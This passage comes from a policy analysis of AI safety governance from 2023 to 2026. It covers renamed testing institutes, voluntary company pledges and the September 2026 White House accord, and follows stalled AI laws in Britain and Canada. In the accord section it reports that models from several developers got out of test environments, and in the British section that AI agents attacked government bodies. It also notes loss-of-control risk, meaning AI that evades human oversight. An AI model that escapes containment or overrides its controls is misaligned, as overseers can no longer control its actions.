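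Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the best case for the term "super intelligence". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he argues that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters, whereas "super intelligence" refers to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. Policymakers do need a word for such systems, but his argument supports having two terms, and Trump told agencies to use one. Under the order, a spam filter is also super intelligence. The October guidance on incidents defines an "SI agent" as essentially a generative model plus software that lets it use tools, and sets no minimum level of ability.

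The order also creates practical problems. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly everything, and American officials now need another term for such a system. Statutes still say "artificial intelligence", including the one that requires agencies to list their uses of it, so anyone tracing a duty from the law to an agency's web page has to search for both terms. Hendrix connects the campaign to Trump's wish for American dominance in the technology. Several technology executives have adopted the term.

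The testing office does the same work as before the order, with the same mandate, agreements and budget, so it is the clearest case of a body being renamed without being given a new task.

### Networks and partnerships

The institutes also belong to an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By early 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old title would have fitted awkwardly, since neither the American nor the British member still had "safety" in its name. The members have continued their technical work, publishing key practices and open questions on measurement. The new title leaves out the purpose of the measurement. Governments can measure a model to find out whether it is dangerous or to help sell it.

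Britain and Canada continued their partnership under another name. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October 2026, builds on a "Science of AI Safety" partnership from May 2024. The two governments promise to work together on security standards, cooperate more closely on technical work, and share more information, including through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Canada's body is still called the AI Safety Institute.

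The "renewed" agreement mostly repeats the two governments' earlier commitment to have their institutes cooperate, though its emphasis on standards and intelligence channels may add something. More than two years after the first agreement, the governments are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and they announced no budget or deadline.

### Which functions survived

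The table sets the six main stages side by side.

| Body | Mandate | Budget | Staff | Access before release | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | Build the state's ability to examine frontier models | £100 million to start | Small team | Promises from three developers | Progress reports |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | Testing, safety research, exchange of information | 2024–25 level promised each year to 2030 | Over 30 technical staff by May 2024 | Voluntary; some models tested early | Test results, free testing software |
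| UK AI Security Institute, since 2025 | Same, with more on crime and security, and no focus on bias | About eight times the American figure | Over 100 technical staff | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Test results, still appearing |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | Testing, guidance, safety research | $10 million to start | Small team | OpenAI and Anthropic | Joint test results, draft guidance |
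| US CAISI, 2025–26 | Testing for security risks, rival countries' models, resisting foreign rules | $10 million a year | Small team; two directors left or lost the post in 2026 | Five developers by May 2026 | Assessments of Chinese models until July 2026, guidance |
| US CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | Same as CAISI | $10 million a year | No permanent director | Same agreements | Guidance only |

Through every renaming, the British and American bodies kept testing models, relying on voluntary access to them and writing guidance. Britain's taskforce became permanent when it was made an institute, and the institute dropped its work on bias when "safety" in its name became "security". In 2025, the American body's mandate dropped general safety research and added tests of rival countries' models.

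In the summer of 2026, the American office kept its name but lost its most important function, publishing its test results. Government testing of American models for hacking ability may have grown since then, because the NSA has far more money and expertise than an office with $10 million. But the NSA's process is classified, so auditors and voters cannot find out whether the tests took place or anyone acted on the results.

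## Reissued pledges: company commitments and AI summits

The institutes can test only the models that companies hand over, and their willingness to do so rests largely on public pledges. Between July 2023 and September 2026, companies and governments issued six prominent texts on the safety of frontier models. None of them is a law or a treaty, and nobody has formally revoked any of them. To find out what became of a promise, we have to look for it in the next text and compare the wording.

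### What companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. They would red-team their models with internal and outside testers, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. They would also study harms to society, apply AI to problems such as cancer, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. These reports were to include the results of adversarial testing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

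The companies intended these promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The White House said in its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order three months later, but Congress passed no such law. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the promises outlasted the order. Formally, the 2023 promises still stand.

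Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 promises about particular models had covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company a year behind OpenAI could have released several models that the promises didn't cover. The September 2023 version covered all of those and also any other model more powerful than the company's own best. But the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) also added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles, which left each company more room to decide how much a promise required.

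Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. One paragraph of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) restates all eight White House promises in the same order. Nine of the signatories had already made those promises in Washington. The promises were new for the other seven, six of which are based outside the United States, in France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. The paragraph is shorter than the White House version and no longer mentions publishing the results of adversarial tests.

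The rest of the Seoul text went further than the White House commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable unless reduced, and to check how close its models came to them. If no safeguard could keep a model below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining its approach before the next summit, in France.

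This is the most demanding promise in the series, but it has many loopholes. Companies choose their own thresholds, though they are supposed to take advice. They consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

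At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a group of developers, including Indian ones, made two much milder promises, to publish anonymised statistics on AI use and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises are useful, particularly in countries whose languages the big developers have neglected, but neither addresses whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Governments collected other pledges, such as Canada's voluntary code for generative AI and a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse. Six companies then signed the White House accord of September 2026, discussed below.

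### What governments promised

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but no company did. The declaration gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, mentions testing as one way to meet it, and encourages them to be open about their plans. That is looser than the summary in *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, which describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. The governments agreed to identify the risks they shared and build their own ability to test models.

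Governments kept the second part of that promise best. The British and American institutes date from the summit, and in Seoul ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link such institutes in a network. An international panel of experts also produced the safety report governments had commissioned.

Governments did not keep their promise on risk thresholds. On the second day of the Seoul meeting, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and to develop proposals before the French summit. The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds, and the work on them lapsed without an announcement.

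About sixty countries signed the Paris statement. It commends the two earlier summits and, in a single clause, notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". Most of the text concerns access to AI, sustainability and work. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

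The United States and Britain did endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later, along with other countries and international organisations, about ninety in total. Its safety provisions mostly support voluntary industry measures and the sharing of technical tools. Support for the declarations grew from 28 countries to about ninety endorsers while their safety content shrank. Longer guest lists explain part of the growth, but a text with few demands is also easier to sign.

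The summits also became less frequent, and their purpose changed. CSIS notes that participants at Bletchley wanted a summit every six months. The Seoul summit came six months later, the Paris summit nine months after that, and the New Delhi summit another twelve months later. Bletchley was called the "AI Safety Summit", Paris the "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit". Before the Paris summit, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics.

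### The texts side by side

The table leaves out promises that do not concern testing, outside review, reporting or thresholds.

| Text and who made it | Testing | Outside review | Reporting | Risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 (7 companies, later 16) | Red-teaming before release | Outside red-teamers, with no body named | Public reports, including test results; information for governments | None |
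| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 (28 countries and the EU) | A responsibility of developers; governments to build testing ability | Governments to develop ways to evaluate models | Developers encouraged to be open about their plans | None, though governments agree to identify shared risks |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (16 companies) | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Outside results considered "as appropriate" | A public framework by the Paris summit; more detail for governments | Each company sets its own and stops if it cannot stay below them |
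| Paris statement, February 2025 (about 60 countries) | None | None | General support for transparency | None |
| New Delhi outcomes, February 2026 (about 90 countries and organisations; some companies) | Companies to test in more languages and settings | None | Companies to publish anonymised usage statistics | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 (6 companies) | Controls that monitor models in training and deployment | An external auditor for each company | Reports to a committee of the company's board | None |
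| **Change from 2023 to 2026** | Recurs in every company text; now covers training, but no longer tied to release | Recurs, and became firmer in 2026 | Public reporting of test results vanished | Appeared once, then vanished |

Both the kind and the strength of outside review changed. An outside red-teamer attacks the model, while an auditor, as the 2026 accord describes the job, checks whether the company's own controls work. A company could pass such an audit by running every test on its list, even if the list left out the test that mattered. But an auditor who looks at the whole system may notice that nobody acted on a red-teamer's findings.

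### Whether companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. They scored each of the 16 signatories on every indicator, giving 1 if the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 provided enough evidence and 0 if they did not.

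The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, and companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

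A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so the scores measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a company has a good reason not to describe its defences. Some zeros also reflect promises that fit the company poorly, since several signatories mostly do not build their own models. The scores probably understate what companies did, but they could overstate what the promises achieved, because the researchers could not tell which practices companies would have adopted anyway.

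Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The White House created no mechanism to monitor them or report progress to the public. By contrast, researchers in Toronto score compliance with G7 promises every year.

The Seoul promise was easier to check because companies had agreed to publish a framework by a fixed date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. By the end of the Paris summit, about ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one, several of them in the final week. The rest, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing comparable. Four more companies had joined since Seoul, and by the end of 2025 about twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework.

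These counts treat unequal frameworks as equal. xAI contributed a draft in Paris that applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months and published it after about six.

Companies can also keep the framework but loosen its terms. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model's training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Both companies explained their changes publicly, as the Seoul text requires. But both changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop if safeguards fall short, because that promise has no exception for competitors' actions.

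### The accord of September 2026

Trump signed the newest text with six companies on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. It goes by two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under its four steps, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

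1. run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that its models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
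4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking follows several recent incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments, and Duball credits the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with setting off the latest push for safety. He also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that the company had ignored them. The fourth step is the best answer to that kind of failure. If OpenAI's own staff had already found the problems, the company needed somebody with power over executives to hear about them, not another promise to look for them. A board committee at least has that power.

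All six companies had signed at least one of the earlier texts. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had signed both the White House commitments and the original Seoul text. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. By the test for a reissue, the accord reissues earlier pledges on testing and outside review, but its plan for board oversight is new. It leaves out the earlier thresholds and published frameworks, which the companies are unlikely to have forgotten.

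*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing meeting but did not sign. They are still signatories of the 2023 and Seoul texts, so their promises now differ from those of their competitors, and a reader has to consult three documents to find out who has promised what.

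Trump called the accord "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also includes a description of it as "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, which binds the people who come after its signatories, the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism.

Trump told reporters why he expected companies to comply. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said, adding that the leaders' companies would be at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other, but they lack access. The accord commits them to regular meetings about standards without giving any of them a right to inspect another's controls.

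### Who monitors the accord

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

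The trade commission's place on the force may matter more than Trump's talk of morality, because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman, is one of the force's three vice-chairs. But Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. A deception case would also need a promise definite enough to break, and a company's lawyers could argue for years over whether it had "robust internal controls".

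The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first ones. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

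These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but most of them are for setting things up. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also do not have to publish what the auditors find. Because the companies choose and pay the auditors, the public needs some way to judge whether an auditor is competent and independent.

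The task force may also close too soon. If its 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, they end on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the January deadline. That would leave it barely enough time to read the companies' new standards, and the auditors might not have reported by then. The administration could extend the task force or give its job to the testing office, which already has agreements with five of the six signatories. As of early December, the administration had announced neither.

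The task force has also told companies to report incidents, which the accord does not ask them to do, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Reporting to the government was part of the 2023 commitments and then became the core of Biden's reporting duty on developers. The task force has now revived it as an instruction, without a statute or regulation behind it.

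### Two readings of the repetition

The sceptical reading is that companies repeat promises because nothing binds them to the earlier ones, and the best evidence for this is outside review. In July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the new commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable. More than three years later, the same companies have until the end of December to hire auditors. If the first promise had bound them, they would already have hired them, and the accord could have dealt with the auditors' findings.

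Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center concludes that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is also sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less dismissive, treating self-regulation as workable if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

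On a hopeful reading, repeated pledges build a norm that lawmakers later adopt, and voluntary texts let companies and officials find out which duties are practical before they become law. The frameworks pledged in Seoul support this reading well. Three companies had frameworks before the pledge and about ten had them nine months later, including companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates that had made no promises to the White House. Legislators in several places have since required such frameworks by law, which would have been harder if no company had ever written one.

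The accord leaves open the possibility of binding rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". The 2023 commitments had been firmer, since the companies expected regulation to replace them.

The voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a submitted model before trusted partners receive it. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* considers whether the framework is a foundation for later statutes or something the administration means to keep indefinitely. It warns that keeping it indefinitely could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability to show for it".

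If repetition builds a norm, as the hopeful reading holds, each text should keep what the last one settled and add to it. That happened between July 2023 and May 2024, when the Seoul text kept the eight promises and added thresholds and a deadline. Later summit texts and the accord dropped the thresholds, and under the accord, reports go to boards, whereas the Seoul text had companies publish. The hopeful reading therefore fits the first year of pledges and the laws that borrowed from them, while the sceptical reading fits the American federal government since 2025.

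Politics in Washington strengthens the sceptical case in the United States. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said an earlier House report on AI legislation had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology and the lack of consensus. A pledge made in those conditions can ease the pressure on legislators, so it may delay the law it is supposed to prepare for.

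Better drafting could settle some of this with little effort. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, that they fit the kind of company signing them, and that the public can verify the results. The accord now has dates, which helps make its goals specific. It is poorly fitted to its signatories, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same four steps as OpenAI. To let the public verify results, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report on what they did to meet each commitment six months after signing, which for the accord would be 29 March 2027.

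## Postponed and abandoned laws: Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union

Congress never passed the rules that companies expected to replace their 2023 promises, but four other governments set out to write their own. British ministers promised a law on the most powerful models but never introduced it. Canada's bill died in committee. Australia's government consulted on mandatory rules and then decided against them. The European Union passed its law but later postponed some of its dates. All four left people waiting for rules, but only some of these outcomes followed from a decision that a minister had to defend.

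### Britain's bill, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI, as Khan (2026) recalls in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the session, followed two weeks later. The king said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which was weaker than promising a bill. None of the forty or so bills on the government's list dealt mainly with AI.

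The *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that ministers had planned a short bill, to be ready within months, requiring developers of large language models to hand them over to the AI Security Institute for testing. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would come within a year and would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding. That month peers also debated a Lords committee's call for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). One speaker supported the committee's report but worried that badly drawn rules would shut out smaller companies.

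The government then postponed the bill twice. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas but were now waiting to see how Trump's administration would treat AI. By June, Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, and this bill had to wait for another session of Parliament. The consultancy SEC Newgate warned that it might not appear until mid-2026, and noted that more than 100 MPs and peers had joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

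The first delay was defensible because nearly all the companies the bill would cover were American, and a few months would show what their own government wanted from them. The second is harder to defend because it made the bill more difficult to pass. Ministers needed little more than their existing majority to make a handful of developers submit models for testing. To settle copyright as well, they needed an agreement between AI companies and the musicians, publishers and film-makers who spent the spring of 2025 fighting them through the House of Lords. Ministers had added approvals to a plan that was already late, the mistake Pressman and Wildavsky warned against.

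Keir Starmer's government continued to work on compulsory pre-release testing, but the work tapered off in his last months as prime minister and did not lead to a bill. A new prime minister took office in mid-2026.

### Burnham breaks up the department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Labour stayed in power, so the manifesto promise still belonged to the governing party. On 21 July Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in February 2023 and which had been responsible for the AI bill and the institute.

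Critics attacked the decision the same day (Koopman 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). A day later, members of the House of Lords used an urgent question to press the government on its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Experts were divided over the reshuffle, which scattered technology policy across government (Ball 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). More than seven weeks after the announcement, ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go (Koopman 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

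By October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was working from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, but responsibility for AI was still spread widely. The Cabinet Office published one of his speeches jointly with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and planning for AI incidents also involved the culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reported to the prime minister.

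Work on compulsory testing had already lapsed under Starmer before the abolition, so the reorganisation does not explain the loss of the AI bill. It may have made the work harder to resume, though, since the officials who knew it best were among those waiting to learn where they would work.

The change also gave AI a minister, Narayan, who attends cabinet. He told an audience in October that Burnham had given him the seat because Britain takes AI seriously, but Khan reports Burnham saying that he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister dedicated to AI.

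Another bill from the abolished department survived. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, had appeared in the same King's Speech of 2024. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, so Parliament was already examining it when Burnham arrived, and it could continue without any action from him. To continue the AI bill, he would have had to find the drafts, choose between the narrow and comprehensive versions, win a place in the timetable and introduce it. The American reporting rule had been just as easy to drop because it was still only a proposal.

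### The measures of October 2026

In the autumn, Narayan came under pressure to legislate. In early September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent systems, according to UnHerd (2026). Reports then emerged that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

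According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan answered that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a lawsuit by the owners of the material, and a developer that buys licences may train as it likes. Copyright also does little about models trained abroad, which are the ones British people use. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its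 claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain.

Four days after Breese's article appeared, Narayan set out a package of measures in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Only one of its main parts was ready to start. The government would extend a programme in which officials use frontier models to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. This is useful protection against attackers, but it places no duty on developers.

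The measures that might be binding were still under discussion. Ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the regime in the cyber bill, which was then in the House of Lords. They wanted ways to identify and report near misses and to learn from incidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the risks under consideration included loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight.

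In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors. He rightly concluded that a law needs an institution able to enforce it. But the comparison also counts against his policy, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's invitation. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical specialists, but no law gives them a similar right to enter AI companies.

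On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. It would help the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the new clause much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

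Both descriptions could be accurate, because ministers often draft a power more widely than the purpose they give for it. If Smith is right, the government may acquire legal authority over foreign developers through a cyber bill while refusing to introduce an AI bill. But no developer would have to do anything until ministers had consulted, written the regulations and put them through Parliament. A later minister who disliked the idea could leave the power unused without repealing anything.

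### The incident centre

In June 2026, in Starmer's last weeks in office, the government funded a centre for dealing with AI incidents. Narayan's October statement does not mention it, though ministers would normally point to a funded centre. He wrote that the government was "taking the first steps" and that officials were "developing our plans" for cases in which AI agents cause serious harm.

But Narayan also announced that he would "establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI". That could be the June centre, promised again without its name, or a new start after the centre lapsed. Nobody has publicly established which. An MP could find out by asking the Treasury whether anyone has spent the June money, and on what.

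A general shortage of money does not explain the silence. On 24 October the government announced a wider funding package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same day, it launched an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The Budget then added £500 million for frontier model testing, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. That single figure covers all of these, so it is unclear how much the institute or an incident centre will get.

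### Four guardrails and a refusal

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons committees, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which systems could improve themselves without human direction. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably helped, had just given the subject some urgency. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails:

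1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with testing, and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Seven weeks earlier, Narayan had described the AI Taskforce as leading the wider work, so Burnham now has two bodies close to him with overlapping jobs.

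The second and third guardrails largely repeat promises that companies had already made in Washington and Seoul. The new element is the hope that governments will work together to hold companies to those promises. Khan objected the next day that "principles are not laws" and pointed out that the government had refused a few weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or a regulator.

Less than two weeks before Burnham spoke, a committee of MPs set out what it would take to make the principles binding. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a model's deployment. The MPs praised the institute but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will get access to models before release, or that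 anyone will act when it and a company disagree about a model's safety. They recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws, new rights for users, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the central part of this, a legal duty to test models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated alone, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

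### The argument about access

Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. Most of the leading developers are American, Britain makes up only a few per cent of the world economy, and a company that found British testing slow or intrusive could launch elsewhere first. Hospitals, banks and the government's own cyber defenders would then work with older models than their attackers. Constantin, citing the *Guardian*, notes that officials also fear a new regulator would end the institute's early access to American models.

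But "access" can mean either the right of British customers to buy a model or the institute's chance to test it before anyone can buy it. A legal duty might put the first at risk, but its purpose would be to secure the second, which the voluntary system has not done. Britain had no AI law when the White House interrupted the institute's access in September 2026. Diplomacy restored it within weeks, which partly supports Reynolds, since Washington might have been less willing to help a country that was regulating American companies, but the interruption shows that doing without a law did not protect Britain.

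Ministers had treated early access as a government achievement. In June a minister told peers that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic did not submit the next version of Mythos.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union offers some evidence for his view. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the large American developers still sell there, though they have launched some products late. But the EU's economy is roughly five times the size of Britain's, so companies have more reason to accept its rules.

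As a compromise, Parliament could pass the testing duty now and let ministers bring it into force once other large markets have an equivalent. That would answer the objection that no country can act alone, and it would create a law for the Manchester Compact to activate. But like the October amendment, it would let ministers wait indefinitely unless Parliament also set a date by which the government must report why it is waiting.

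Until Reynolds spoke, ministers could present the bill as delayed. Kyle had postponed it, and the testing work under Starmer may have lapsed without anyone deciding to end it. Reynolds made a choice and gave his reasons in public, so MPs can now challenge them. The government has nevertheless retained Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary", which lets it avoid saying that it has dropped the manifesto commitment.

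### Canada: a lapse, and then a choice

Canada's government had got much further than Britain's. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of "high-impact" and much else to later regulations. Critics objected that Parliament could not tell what it was voting for. The minister responsible offered substantial amendments in late 2023, partly to cover general-purpose models, and a parliamentary committee was still going through the bill clause by clause a year later.

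On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued. Prorogation ended the session, so all unfinished government bills died, including C-27. The Commons could have voted to revive C-27 when it returned on 24 March, but Mark Carney, the new prime minister, called an election the day before.

Canada's Act lapsed without anyone deciding to abandon it, though the bill's nearly 31 months in Parliament had made that likely. The bill combined AI with privacy, which tied the Act to a separate dispute, much as Kyle's comprehensive bill later tied testing to copyright.

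Carney won the election and in May 2025 appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. Within a month, Solomon said that the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation, and that the lapsed Act would not return in its old form. He turned to privacy, data and a new national AI strategy that emphasized getting businesses to use the technology.

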